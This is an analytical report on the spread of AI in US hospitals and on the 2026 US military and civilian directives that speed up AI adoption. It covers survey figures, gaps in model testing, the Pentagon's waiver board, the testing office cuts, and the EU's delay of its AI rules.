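Public hospitals often lack the money for robots and scanners, but AI software has spread quickly even among hospitals with few resources. In *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026) analysed a 2025 survey of 2,203 non-federal American hospitals and found that 81% used some kind of AI. Generative AI was used by 77% and predictive AI by 69%. The most common use, at 73% of hospitals, was drafting notes from conversations with patients. Hospitals adopted generative AI faster than they adopted electronic patient records between 2011 and 2014, when the government paid them large incentives to adopt the records.

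The 2024 survey that Everson and colleagues analysed covered only generative AI built into the patient record system. Use of these built-in tools rose from 31.5% of hospitals in 2024 to 61% in 2025, slightly more than the 56% that had said they were using them or would be within a year. The 77% figure also includes tools outside the record system, so comparing it with 31.5% exaggerates the rise.

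Other definitions of adoption give much lower figures. *Private equity ownership and artificial intelligence adoption by hospitals* (Friebel, Arnold and colleagues, 2026) counted only hospitals that had fully integrated AI into at least one area of their work, and 33% of 2,290 hospitals had done so in 2024. *Patterns of Artificial Intelligence Adoption by Hospitals* (Goldfarb, He and Teodoridis, 2025) got 27% from a survey about AI for running the hospital, 14% from records of staff with AI skills and 8% from research publications.

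### Public, nonprofit and for-profit hospitals

In the United States, private nonprofit hospitals are ahead of both for-profit and government hospitals in adopting AI. For-profit hospitals should lead if the pursuit of profit drove a race to adopt it, and government hospitals should lead if public bodies were unusually prone to rush.

The clearest example is ambient AI tools. *Ambient AI Tool Adoption in US Hospitals and Associated Factors* (Yang and Graetz, 2026) identified 2,784 hospitals that used Epic's patient record system in June 2025 and found that 62.6% had adopted an ambient tool. It counted a hospital as an adopter if Epic showed that its health system had installed, or was installing, one of the 12 ambient tools in Epic's marketplace. The table lists the study's results by ownership alongside those of other surveys. Government hospitals here are those owned by states, counties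 or cities.

| Tool and year | Government | Nonprofit | For-profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive AI, 2023 | 39% | 75% | 60% |
| Predictive AI, 2024 | 44% | 80% | 69% |
| Generative AI in the record system, 2024 | 16.9% | 41.1% | 6.5% |
| Ambient AI at hospitals with Epic, 2025 | 45.0% | 70.2% | 28.8% |

The figures on predictive AI come from *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI* (2025), published by ASTP, the US health department's technology policy office. The 2024 figures on generative AI come from Everson and colleagues. Only the figures on ambient AI are adjusted for other differences between hospitals, such as size, location and finances.

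Hospitals with heavier workloads or stronger operating margins were also more likely to have adopted ambient AI. After adjustment, adoption was 73.1% in the quarter of hospitals with the heaviest workload per employee and 61.7% in the quarter with the lightest. Adoption was 67.6% in the quarter with the strongest operating margins and 58.0% in the quarter with the weakest. These differences are consistent with hospitals buying the tools to relieve overworked staff, and with richer hospitals being better able to afford them.

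This ordering does not rule out competitive pressure. Nonprofit hospitals also compete for patients and doctors, and Friebel and colleagues cite research showing that they respond to financial incentives much as for-profit hospitals do. For-profit hospitals may also have been waiting until the return was clearer. In the 2024 survey, 51.4% of them said they planned to start using generative AI within a year. Richwine and colleagues found no clear difference in its use between for-profit and government hospitals by 2025, after adjusting for other characteristics.

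Most of the public sector's apparent lag comes from the kinds of hospitals that governments own. *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* (Huang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) combined the 2023 and 2024 surveys and found that 51.4% of government hospitals and 82.7% of nonprofits used predictive models, a gap of 31 points. Adjusting for size, location, electronic health record supplier and membership of a larger health system reduced the gap to 4.4 points. The same adjustment moved for-profit hospitals from 18 points ahead of government hospitals to 8.5 points behind.

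Yang and Graetz did not adjust for whether a hospital belonged to a health system, which may explain part of the 25-point gap in ambient AI adoption between nonprofit and government hospitals. They also counted every hospital in a system as an adopter if the system had adopted a tool, even if it was still installing the tool in just one hospital. This would inflate the figures most for owners with large systems. The study covered only Epic's customers. It also did not measure competition, so it cannot show whether hospitals with more rivals adopted sooner.

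For-profit hospitals also have very different kinds of owners. Friebel and colleagues estimated that 33% of hospitals owned by private equity firms had fully integrated AI in 2024, compared with 9% of other for-profit hospitals and 32% of nonprofit and government hospitals combined. Access to capital might explain the difference better than the profit motive. But only 70 private equity hospitals and 105 other for-profit hospitals answered, and the difference was no longer statistically significant in some of the researchers' checks.

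### Do hospitals with more rivals use more AI?

Chen and Yan (2026), in *Hospital market concentration and hospital adoption of artificial intelligence and machine learning*, tested the effect of local competition on AI adoption. They expected hospitals in concentrated markets, where a few hospitals treat most patients, to use less AI because they face less pressure. They used the 2025 survey and calculated the Herfindahl-Hirschman index for each region from hospitals' shares of admissions. On the usual scale, a monopoly scores 10,000. Chen and Yan classed markets below 1,000 as competitive and those above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

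After adjustment, hospitals in highly concentrated markets were 0.2 percentage points more likely to use generative AI than those in competitive markets, with a margin of error from 4.9 points less likely to 5.2 points more likely. Using generative AI both inside and outside the patient record system was 6.7 points more common in concentrated markets, the opposite of what Chen and Yan had predicted. But they tested many outcomes, and this result only just reached statistical significance. Neither measure of predictive AI use was clearly linked to concentration.

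Membership of a health system was far more strongly associated with AI use. Member hospitals were 31 to 39 percentage points more likely to use each type of AI both inside and outside the record system. Hospitals in accountable care organisations, groups of providers that can earn more by controlling the cost of patients' care, were also more likely to use AI.

Chen and Yan's result is the most direct evidence so far on competition and hospital AI, and it counts against a large effect on whether hospitals use AI at all. Wright and colleagues, by contrast, found a strong link between competition and robotic prostate surgery. Chen and Yan's result does not rule out an effect on timing. By 2025, 80% of the hospitals in their sample used generative AI. If rivalry had led some to adopt in 2023 instead of 2025, a 2025 survey could not distinguish them from later adopters. To detect such an effect,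 researchers would need to know when each hospital and its neighbours adopted a tool.

The index may also misclassify markets, because Chen and Yan treated hospitals with the same owner as separate. A region with 12 hospitals of equal size scores 833 if each hospital is counted separately, which makes the market competitive. If three companies own four hospitals each, the score by owner is 3,333, which makes it highly concentrated. According to the American Medical Association, 99% of American hospital markets score above 1,800. Some of the hospitals that Chen and Yan placed in competitive markets may therefore have had few independent rivals.

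### The evaluation gap

An AI model that works well in one hospital may fail in another if patients there are older, doctors record symptoms differently or a disease is less common. Hospitals can check how well a model works for them by running it on their own records. The evaluation gap is the difference between the share of institutions using a tool and the share that have tested it on their own population.

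Nong and colleagues produced the best-known figures on how many hospitals adopt AI and how many test it. They analysed answers from 2,425 hospitals to the 2023 survey, according to *New study analyzes hospitals' use of AI-assisted predictive tools* (McDill, 2025). About 65% of the hospitals used predictive models. Of these hospitals, 61% had evaluated their models for accuracy and 44% for bias, meaning that a model makes more mistakes for some groups of patients than for others.

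The last two figures are based on only the 1,696 hospitals that used models, as MedTech Dive reports. Those hospitals are 70% of the 2,425, but the published figure is 65% because the researchers gave more weight to the kinds of hospital that answered less often. *Moving beyond the benchmarks* mistakenly describes all 2,425 as model users.

The 44% also covers only hospitals that had checked all or most of their models for bias. ASTP's analysis of the same survey shows that another 29% had checked some or a few, so most hospitals had done at least some checking.

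ASTP's figures show that hospitals both used and tested predictive AI more in 2024 than in 2023. Among hospitals that used it, the share that had checked all or most of their models rose from 63% to 71% for accuracy and from 44% to 57% for bias. The gap between use and bias testing also narrowed. In 2023, 66% of all hospitals used predictive AI and 29% (44% of that 66%) had also checked most of their models for bias, a gap of 37 points. In 2024, 71% used it and 40% (57% of that 71%) had also checked most of their models for bias, a gap of about 31 points.

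The gap differs greatly between types of hospital.

| Hospitals in 2024 | Used predictive AI | Users that had checked all or most models for bias | Evaluation gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government | 44% | 43% | 25 points |
| Nonprofit | 80% | 55% | 36 points |
| For-profit | 69% | 83% | 12 points |
| Independent | 37% | 31% | 26 points |
| Part of a health system | 86% | 62% | 33 points |

A gap can be wide because many hospitals use AI or because few of those hospitals test it. Nonprofits have the widest gap in the table because so many of them use predictive AI. Patients at a hospital that uses it have more reason to worry if the hospital is independent, since 69% of independent hospitals using predictive AI had not reported checking most of their models for bias. Government hospitals also did poorly at checking accuracy. Among those using predictive AI, the share that had checked most of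 their models for accuracy was 55% in 2023 and 53% in 2024, while the share among nonprofits rose from 60% to 72%.

These answers probably overstate local testing. The survey asked whether hospitals had evaluated models with data "from your hospital or health system", so a rural hospital could answer yes if its health system had tested a model only at a city hospital. The for-profit figures may reflect a few large chains giving the same answer for many hospitals. In 2024, respondents at 21% of hospitals using models did not know whether anyone had checked the models for bias, even though the survey was meant for the person who knew most about the hospital's IT.

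The survey asked about testing predictive models, not generative AI, so the best available clue is whether hospitals that test their predictive models adopt newer tools sooner or later than others. Everson and colleagues grouped hospitals that use predictive models by how many of three practices (accuracy checks, bias checks and later monitoring) they followed for most models, and found an uneven pattern.

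| Practices followed | Used generative AI in 2024 | Planned to within a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.2% | 19.4% |
| One | 61.1% | 17.6% |
| Two | 55.0% | 21.1% |
| All three | 40.2% | 40.2% |

Hospitals that tested nothing were mostly slow to adopt. Among those that tested, the most thorough adopted later. After adjustment, hospitals that followed all three practices were 12 percentage points less likely than those that followed one to be using generative AI already rather than planning to. Everson and colleagues suggest that some hospitals have the skills to adopt AI but want stronger evidence first. If so, their caution delayed adoption by about a year.

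The same study suggests that copying ("mimetic processes") contributes to the rapid spread of generative AI, as do hopes of reducing burnout and treating more patients. But the survey included no questions about why hospitals adopted it.

### Why a hospital may use a model it cannot test

Hospitals with fewer resources are less likely to use AI and, when they do, less likely to test it. Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* reports that local testing in the 2023 survey was more common at hospitals that had high margins, belonged to a health system or had built their own models. Liu (2026) found in *Telehealth Scale and Artificial Intelligence Adoption Tiers Across Clinical and Operational Domains* that hospitals with the most clinical AI typically spent $1.82 million a year per bed, compared with $1.08 million at hospitals with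 none. Liu counted hospitals that left the questions blank as having none.

A poor hospital can acquire a model without having the skills to check it. In 2024, 80% of hospitals with predictive AI used models from the company that supplied their patient records system, as did 86% of government hospitals with predictive AI. The supplier has already connected the model to the hospital's data, so the hospital may have to do little more than switch it on. Nong told McDill that hospitals with fewer resources buy such products "off the shelf", although the designers may have had very different patients in mind.

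Testing the model is much harder. Someone must collect past cases, find out what happened to each patient, run the model on the records as they stood at the time, and compare its output with the actual outcomes. A small hospital needs roughly the same skills for this as a large one but has fewer patients to spread the cost over.

A small hospital also has fewer cases to test a model on, so even a careful test may not show whether the model works well. Suppose a model meant to detect sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, catches 70% of cases in a test. If the hospital tested it on 500 past cases, the true rate is probably between 66% and 74%. With 20 cases, it could plausibly be anywhere from 48% to 85%. Checking for bias is even harder, because the hospital must divide those 20 patients into groups.

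According to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says*, Nong and colleagues suggested that cost and a lack of technical skill deter some hospitals from testing AI. Others may have no financial incentive to test, underestimate the possible harm or believe that testing isn't required.

A supplier's assurances are a poor substitute for independent testing. In an independent test, Epic's sepsis model scored 0.63, far below its advertised performance, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. According to *Bending the patient safety curve*, Epic had already supplied the model to hundreds of hospitals without any published critical evaluation.

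But using an untested model is not always premature, because a hospital gains little by waiting if it will learn nothing in the meantime. It gains more if a larger hospital with similar patients, or a public testing centre, will soon publish results. The lower rate of testing at poorer hospitals is therefore better evidence that they lack testing capacity than that competitive pressure makes them hurry.

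### Public and private providers in Brazil

Few surveys outside the United States separate public from private providers, but Brazil's annual TIC Saúde survey of technology in health facilities does. In 2024, about 1% of public facilities used AI, compared with 6% of private ones, according to CGI.br/NIC.br, the bodies responsible for the survey.

Part of that difference comes from the mix of facilities, since the public sector runs many basic clinics. Among facilities with more than 50 beds, 11% of public ones used AI, compared with 16% of public and private ones together. Among services that provide tests and scans, 7% used AI, both in the public sector and overall. Large public hospitals in Brazil thus seem to be somewhat behind private ones in using AI, but by much less than the public sector as a whole.

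Cetic.br (2026), the research centre that conducts the survey, reported that 18% of all facilities and 31% of those with more than 50 beds used AI in 2025. Much of this apparent surge may come from a change in the questionnaire. According to Cetic.br's notes on the 2025 survey, interviewers had previously asked only facilities with an IT department about AI. In 2025 they asked every facility with a computer and added generative AI to the list of tools.

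### How AI software differs from robots and scanners

The evidence of an arms race in hospital equipment is stronger than any evidence in these surveys. Software differs from equipment in some ways that suggest hospitals will feel less pressure to match their rivals' AI, and in others that suggest any pressure they do feel will have more effect.

The main reason to expect less pressure is that patients rarely see the software. Prostate patients travelled to hospitals with robots. *Paying for Progress* (2026) shows that patients also follow new heart treatments, in this case valve replacement without open surgery. In 2012, offering it brought a hospital an estimated 21 extra patients a year, nine of whom had open surgery anyway. Attracting patients accounted for nine-tenths of the value of adopting it. Software that predicts which patients will fall is unlikely to attract patients from other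 towns. Aydin, Agac and Mon (2026) found that American hospitals with more AI had more admissions in 2022, but this may be because busy hospitals buy more AI.

Some AI is easier for patients and doctors to notice. Richwine and colleagues found that 32% of hospitals had a chatbot for patients in 2025 and 42% used AI to write messages to them. Doctors use ambient AI tools every day and can ask about them when choosing an employer. Competition for staff may therefore affect the adoption of ambient AI more than competition for patients does, and an index based on admissions would largely fail to measure competition for staff.

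Software can also pay for itself without attracting more patients. ASTP found that among hospitals using predictive AI, the share applying it to billing rose from 36% in 2023 to 61% in 2024, the fastest growth of any use. Friebel and colleagues cite early evidence that AI-assisted billing increases health spending. If a tool helps a hospital collect more from insurers, the hospital has a reason to buy it whether or not neighbouring hospitals have one.

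Bundling AI with record systems speeds up adoption but weakens the case that rivalry between hospitals causes it, since neighbours that share a supplier may adopt together even if they aren't competing. In 2024, 90% of hospitals with the leading record system used predictive AI, compared with 50% of other hospitals. Rivalry among suppliers could still rush tools into hospitals that face no competitive pressure. Bundling matters less for generative AI, since 85% of hospitals that use it have tools from companies other than their record supplier, and 61% have tools from that supplier.

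A low starting price strengthens competitive pressure, because a hospital that could never afford its neighbour's surgical robot may be able to afford its AI software. The American Hospital Association's *4 Actions to Close Hospitals’ Predictive AI Gap* (2025) warns that for rural and independent hospitals the technology gap "can become a care gap", which gives them another reason to catch up. But Friebel and colleagues report that hospitals often need $2.5–5 million up front for AI, more than the price of a surgical robot, and wait 18 to 24 months for a positive return. Switching on a feature in existing software may cost little, while a hospital-wide programme can cost as much as major equipment.

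Being able to withdraw software makes early adoption more tempting but less dangerous. In the earlier example of two hospitals, a good tool was worth 10, a bad one did 12 in harm, and testing first was worth 4. Suppose a hospital could notice a bad tool and switch it off after a quarter of the harm, or 3. Adopting at once would then be worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 3 = 3.5. Both hospitals would rush if rivalry put more than 0.5 at stake, down from 5, but each would end up only 0.5 worse off than if both had tested first.

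This protection depends on monitoring. If managers count on switching off a bad tool but nobody checks how it performs, they will rush just as readily, and each hospital will get −1 instead of 4. Many hospitals could make this mistake. Huang and colleagues found that in 2024, 58% of hospitals with predictive models monitored all or most of them after installation. In ASTP's figures, the share was 48% for government hospitals and 38% for independent ones.

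Frequent updates to AI models give hospitals a reason to wait for a better version, which weakens the pressure to buy now. But they also make testing a continuing expense, because a result for one version may not hold for the next. A surgical robot changes little between a trial and the operations that follow it, whereas a hospital that tests an AI model in January may be using a different version by June without having decided to adopt it.

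## Official directives that cite rivals as a reason to move faster

Armed forces are more open than hospitals about adopting technology because of their rivals. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, head of the Pentagon, sent its senior leaders and commanders a six-page memorandum, *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (Department of War, 2026). The Department of War is the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense. The memorandum gives competition as a reason to adopt AI faster and sets out a plan to loosen the rules that slow adoption.

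### The January memorandum

Hegseth writes that "Military AI is going to be a race for the foreseeable future" and that "speed wins". He believes the United States is ahead and wants it to extend its lead. The unclassified text does not name any rival country or describe any rival's system, but there is also a classified annex.

In his directive, Hegseth writes that staff must accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of ...". AI researchers use "alignment" for how closely a system's behaviour matches what its developers or users intend. If he means it this way, he is asking staff to tolerate systems that sometimes do things nobody wanted. But he never defines the word and may mean something looser.

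The missing definition matters because the strategy covers very different uses of AI. One of its seven leading projects gives chatbots to three million military and civilian staff. Another develops AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, to help manage battles through to "kill chain execution" (the steps from finding a target to attacking it). Hegseth's sentence does not distinguish between a chatbot that misstates the rules on leave and an agent that picks out the wrong building, although both are imperfectly aligned.

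Hegseth also orders the removal of "blockers" to fast experimentation and fielding. His list covers data sharing, security approvals for software, testing and certification, contracting and hiring. "Blockers to" testing could mean whatever slows testing, but the list ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", which suggests that Hegseth sees testing itself as an obstacle.

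A new Barrier Removal Board meets monthly and can waive any requirement that is not set by law. That includes safeguards that exist only as departmental policy, such as Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons. The legal duty to test major weapons under realistic conditions still applies.

The memorandum calls for the department to deploy the latest AI models within 30 days of public release, and makes this a main criterion for choosing suppliers. The timetable therefore depends on when American companies release products, not on what an adversary has deployed. In the Department of War's *War Department Launches AI Acceleration Strategy to Secure American Military AI Dominance*, Under Secretary Emil Michael promises to "match the velocity of America's AI industry".

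The strategy also creates rivalry inside the Pentagon. Officials will rank AI projects by speed and impact, and future funding will depend mainly on a system's use and its effect on missions. Military exercises that make no meaningful use of AI face a funding review. An officer who asks for another month of testing may therefore lose funding to a colleague who doesn't, whatever foreign armies are doing. NHS league tables put similar pressure on hospital managers, but they do not rank hospitals by speed of technology adoption.

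### The case for accepting the risk

The main argument for haste is that military weakness is dangerous in itself. A hospital that waits for a better tool can usually treat its patients in the old way, but an army that waits may have to fight a better-equipped enemy before its tests are finished. Hegseth said in a speech about the strategy that the department now treated barriers to AI development as "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences", as Lopez reported in *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*.

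An example shows when this argument succeeds. Suppose a new system needs three months of testing and has a one in five chance of being defective. In a war, a sound system is worth +100 and a defective one −150. On average, an untested system is worth 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 150 = 50, and a tested one is worth 0.8 × 100 = 80 because the army does not use it if it is defective.

Let p be the chance that war breaks out during the three months of testing, and q the chance that it breaks out later but before a defect in an untested system would be discovered. Skipping the test gains 50p, because the army has the system if war comes early, but loses 30q, because the system may fail if war comes later. Skipping the test is therefore better only if p is more than 0.6 times q.

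If p is 2% and q is 10%, skipping the test gains 1 and loses 3, so the army should run the test. If both are 10%, skipping it gains 5 and loses 3, so the army should skip it. Hegseth tells staff to weigh risks "as if we were at war", which amounts to assuming p is 100%. Under that assumption, the army should skip the test for almost any system that is useful on average, however unlikely a war is in the next three months.

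Supporters of the strategy also argue that soldiers learn more about a system by using it than testers do by studying it. Hegseth wants feedback from operators "within days not years". If operators would find any defect within a few weeks, there is little reason to delay deployment.

Slow testing can also leave soldiers with outdated tools. If a company releases a better model every three months and the Pentagon takes six months to approve each one, the newest approved model would be between six and nine months old. A 30-day limit would reduce that to between one and four months.

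Some of the rules may not have been worth keeping. An article in War on the Rocks, a defence and foreign policy website, argues that removing non-statutory barriers was long overdue. It says the harder task is building the staff, policies and infrastructure to use AI widely, and asks whether the department can evaluate a system before deploying it.

### The critics' reply

Critics object that the memorandum removes checks without replacing them. Jessica Tillipman, an expert on government procurement law, told WashingtonExec (2026) that 30 days was "an extraordinary pace" for a department that had spent years building its testing frameworks. She also noted that the memorandum mentions no compensating controls for waivers. Such controls might limit an untested system to low-risk work or require a person to review everything it produces.

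Field use is also a poor way to find some defects. Staff who use a chatbot every day will soon notice that it is slow or confusing, but they are much less likely to discover a rare error in identifying targets or a weakness that an enemy is saving for a war. In the example, q stays high for these hard-to-find defects.

A weapon that fails can also weaken an army. Congress created the Pentagon's independent testing office in 1983 after scandals that included malfunctioning M16 rifles in Vietnam, according to an August 2026 letter from members of Congress (Office of Senator Warren, 2026). The office is called DOT&E, after its head, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation.

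Realistic tests often find serious problems. DOT&E assessed the effectiveness of 167 systems in fiscal years 2016 to 2024 and judged only 89 of them (53%) operationally effective, according to its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026). Most of those assessed were conventional weapons and support systems, so the figure doesn't estimate how often military AI fails. But it suggests that a one in five chance of a defect may be too optimistic for a new military system.

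Better testing could satisfy both sides to some extent. In December 2025, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, recommended that the Pentagon involve testers earlier and test in repeated short rounds. The Pentagon fully agreed with seven of GAO's 13 recommendations, partly agreed with five and rejected one. By August 2026 it had carried out none of them, according to the letter from members of Congress. DOT&E itself wants to merge the separate tests that contractors, developers and operational testers now run, so that weapons reach troops sooner.

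Speed and safety therefore conflict less than Hegseth's sentence implies. The risk of military weakness best justifies moving fast when a system meets an urgent threat, cannot be tested sooner and would do limited harm if it failed. It does not justify a general rule for three million people, most of whom will use AI for office work, where a delay would give no enemy an immediate advantage.

### The June memorandum

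Five months later President Trump signed a broader directive for the armed forces, intelligence agencies and other national security bodies. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) also cites rivals, criticizing earlier administrations for slowing the adoption of AI while competitors deployed it with "little regard for appropriate human oversight or civil liberties". Trump contrasts the rivals' lax safeguards with American values and does not argue for copying them.

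*President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), a White House fact sheet on the memorandum, also presents faster adoption as a way to "meet surging demand", so rivalry is not the only official motive.

The June memorandum requires agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and make the most advanced models widely available to staff "without delay". It gave them 120 days to revise their purchasing procedures so that they could quickly adopt new models from several suppliers.

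But the June text has much more to say about safeguards than the January one. It requires AI systems to be:

- reliable, meaning that they perform as required under given conditions
- robust, meaning that they keep working in varied circumstances, including ones outside their intended use
- steerable, meaning that people can shape their internal behaviour towards chosen objectives
- controllable, meaning that people can monitor them and correct them when necessary.

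Steerability is close to what AI researchers mean by alignment, so Trump required something that Hegseth had told staff to accept in imperfect form. The two positions are compatible because no system is perfectly steerable, but neither text sets a minimum standard.

The June memorandum also requires rigorous testing and orders the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to draw up standard testing methods within 120 days, by early October. It includes plans for a test range for national security AI, if Congress funds it. Commanders and agency heads remain accountable for ensuring that AI is used lawfully.

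Experts disagree about how much these requirements will achieve. In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Vinh Nguyen, formerly the chief responsible AI officer at the National Security Agency, thinks the directive treats speed and safeguards as "joint requirements rather than a trade-off". Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, finds more continuity than change from the Biden memorandum in the same piece, but questions whether people will trust this White House to carry out the new directive, which replaced it. In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, accuses the directive of paying "lip service" to constitutional rights.

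The memorandum's effects depend largely on rules it requires others to write. It gave Hegseth 90 days, until early September, to update Directive 3000.09. A week after the signing, Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth asking how the department would reduce the risks if a rapid rewrite shortened testing or limited human judgement over the use of force. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* still described the update as pending in late July. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that a Senate panel approved its own rules that month.

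The June directive requires Hegseth to bring the department's policies into line with the new guidance once it is out. It does not mention the January memorandum or abolish its Barrier Removal Board, so whether the board can still waive a particular test may depend on how the guidance is worded.

### Suppliers' limits on use

Companies that sell AI can impose their own safeguards by forbidding certain uses. But Hegseth's January memorandum calls for models free from usage policies that "may limit lawful military applications", and orders officials to add "any lawful use" language to contracts for AI services within 180 days.

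Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, refused to drop two limits from its contract. Nguyen describes them as bans on using its model in lethal autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance within the United States. The Pentagon responded by designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk and turning to other companies. By May 2026 it had agreements with eight suppliers for its classified networks. The Washington Examiner's *Understanding the Pentagon's push to become an 'AI-first fighting force'* lists them as SpaceX, OpenAI, Oracle, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. The Pentagon said the companies had agreed to "lawful operational use".

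The June memorandum requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable or materially change an AI system that troops depend on without the government's approval. Agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, although agency heads can grant exceptions for up to a year.

The government has a reasonable case for controlling its own weapons. A supplier that could switch off a system in wartime would endanger the soldiers using it, and voters did not choose the supplier's managers. But "any lawful use" protects people only as well as the law does, and AI may enable harmful uses that lawmakers have not considered. Nguyen argues that Congress should set the limits.

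The dispute was mainly about who controls the technology and only partly about speed, but it does show a drawback of rapid adoption. Ma (2026), in *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'*, reported that defence leaders had come to realise how indispensable Anthropic was and that they risked losing access. A department that builds its work around one supplier's model may find it hard to stop using it.

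### Civilian rules in the United States

Rivalry also influenced the rules for civilian agencies, but it changed their safeguards less than Hegseth's language might suggest. In January 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14179, which made it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". The order required the White House Office of Management and Budget to revise its 2024 memoranda on AI to fit that policy. In April 2025 the office replaced the main one, M-24-10, with M-25-21.

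The earlier memorandum had separate categories for AI that affects people's rights and AI that affects their safety. The later one combines them as "high-impact" AI. Agencies must apply minimum practices to these systems or stop using them.

| Safeguard | 2024 memorandum | 2025 memorandum |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before use | Required | Kept |
| Impact assessment | Required | Kept |
| Monitoring after deployment | Required | Kept |
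| Staff training and human oversight | Required | Kept |
| Independent review | Separate requirement | Merged into the impact assessment |
| Checks for discrimination | Separate requirement | Replaced by an assessment of effects on civil rights |
| Public consultation | Feedback from affected communities | Feedback from users and the public |
| Human review and appeal | Required for AI affecting rights | Kept |
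| Notice to people harmed by a decision | Required for AI affecting rights | No separate requirement |
| Option to refuse an AI decision | Required for AI affecting rights, where practicable | Dropped |

Most of the technical checks survived. The largest losses were in protections for people affected by a decision. People who do not know that AI helped refuse them a benefit will find it harder to use their right to appeal. The Trump administration may have dropped the separate check for discrimination for reasons that have little to do with speed, since it opposes diversity and equity programmes in general.

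Both memoranda let an agency's chief AI officer waive a practice, but only after a written assessment of the particular system. The officer must find that following the practice would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would seriously obstruct critical work. The Pentagon's January memorandum is much less strict, because Hegseth gives the Barrier Removal Board no test to apply before it grants a waiver.

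The change also gave agencies more than a year of extra time. The 2024 memorandum had required them to have the practices in place by December 2024, and the 2025 version moved the deadline to April 2026. Until then, an agency could use a system without meeting the full list, so citizens could be subject to a system that lacked some of the safeguards.

OMB also issued new purchasing guidance in April 2025. In a later GAO audit, officials at five federal departments and agencies described difficulties in buying AI, including getting access to experts and testing systems early and continuously. A testing requirement cannot do much at an agency with nobody to run the tests, as small hospitals have found with predictive models.

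A formal safeguard can also fail if staff get a tool before anyone applies the safeguard to it. FedScoop reported that the Veterans Affairs inspector general said the department gave clinical staff AI chat tools without proper oversight.

The June memorandum gave officials until early September to write a governance policy for national security that is as consistent as possible, "to the extent appropriate", with civilian rules such as M-25-21. If they follow the civilian model closely, soldiers and intelligence officers will work under more specific safeguards than those in the January memorandum.

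### Europe's postponement

The European Union has achieved a similar result in a different way, by delaying safeguards that had not yet taken effect. Its AI Act of 2024 requires risk management, good-quality data, record-keeping and human oversight for "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide who gets welfare benefits, a school place or asylum. The Act does not cover AI used only for military purposes.

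Most of the high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed postponing them until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as welfare and policing, and until August 2028 at the latest for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

The main official reason was that European standards bodies had not finished the technical standards that explain how to comply, and that some countries had not chosen the authorities to enforce the rules. The Commission also presented its wider package of changes to digital law as a way to cut companies' costs and encourage innovation. Concern about Europe's competitiveness was part of the background, but the Commission did not argue that hospitals or ministries must deploy AI sooner to keep up with those in other countries.

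Postponement might be better than imposing rules that nobody knows how to follow. Without standards, a hospital might abandon a useful tool out of caution or carelessly fill in forms that prove nothing. But public bodies can continue to deploy high-risk systems during the delay, with fewer protections for the people affected. The original Act already gave public authorities until August 2030 to make systems comply if they were on the market before the rules applied.

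The European case is therefore weak evidence that competitive pressure affects public institutions. It is better evidence that ordinary administrative reasons can cause safeguards to arrive later than the technology.

### What followed at the Pentagon

The directives do not show whether a unit skipped a test, or whether it would have run that test if Hegseth had never mentioned a race. Establishing either would require records of what happened afterwards, which are sparse so far.

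AI use has spread quickly. The Pentagon opened its GenAI.mil platform to staff in December 2025, a month before the strategy. By April 2026, staff had used it to create 100,000 agents, a senior official told DefenseScoop (2026). But that number does not show what the agents do, how many people still use them or whether anyone checked them.

The best evidence on safeguards concerns DOT&E, the testing office. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered it to eliminate functions not required by law and to cut its staff. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) examined the consequences.

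| | Before the order | After the order |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised civilian posts | 89 in May 2025 | 30 in June 2025, 45 in January 2026 |
| Weapons programmes under oversight | 265 in fiscal year 2024 | 173 in fiscal year 2025 |

The posts are the totals of the units that GAO lists. The letter from members of Congress gives a higher starting figure of 126.

GAO concluded that the changes had reduced the office's capacity to oversee testing. Remaining staff said they had been given more programmes, or programmes in fields they did not know well, and thought this made it more likely that weapons with undocumented faults would reach troops. However, the fall in the number of programmes exaggerates the loss of oversight, because the office merged some entries on its list and kept others under one type of oversight but not another, according to DOT&E's annual report.

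Oversight is especially limited for programmes on the middle tier of acquisition, a fast-track route. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that DOT&E received $10.6 million in 2024 to oversee more of these programmes, and was overseeing 15 of roughly 110 by February 2026. DOT&E staff told GAO they were concerned that the armed services could use the fast track to avoid some tests. GAO suggested that Congress consider whether the law should explicitly require oversight of these programmes. A rule that protects only safeguards required by law is much weaker if the law does not clearly cover the fastest programmes.

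The January memorandum cannot have caused these cuts, because Hegseth ordered them more than seven months earlier. They also affected the testing of every kind of weapon. One stated aim of the order was to save more than $300 million a year, so cost-cutting may explain the cuts as well as rivalry does. But when the Pentagon told its staff to field AI faster, the cuts had already reduced its independent testers' capacity to check the results.

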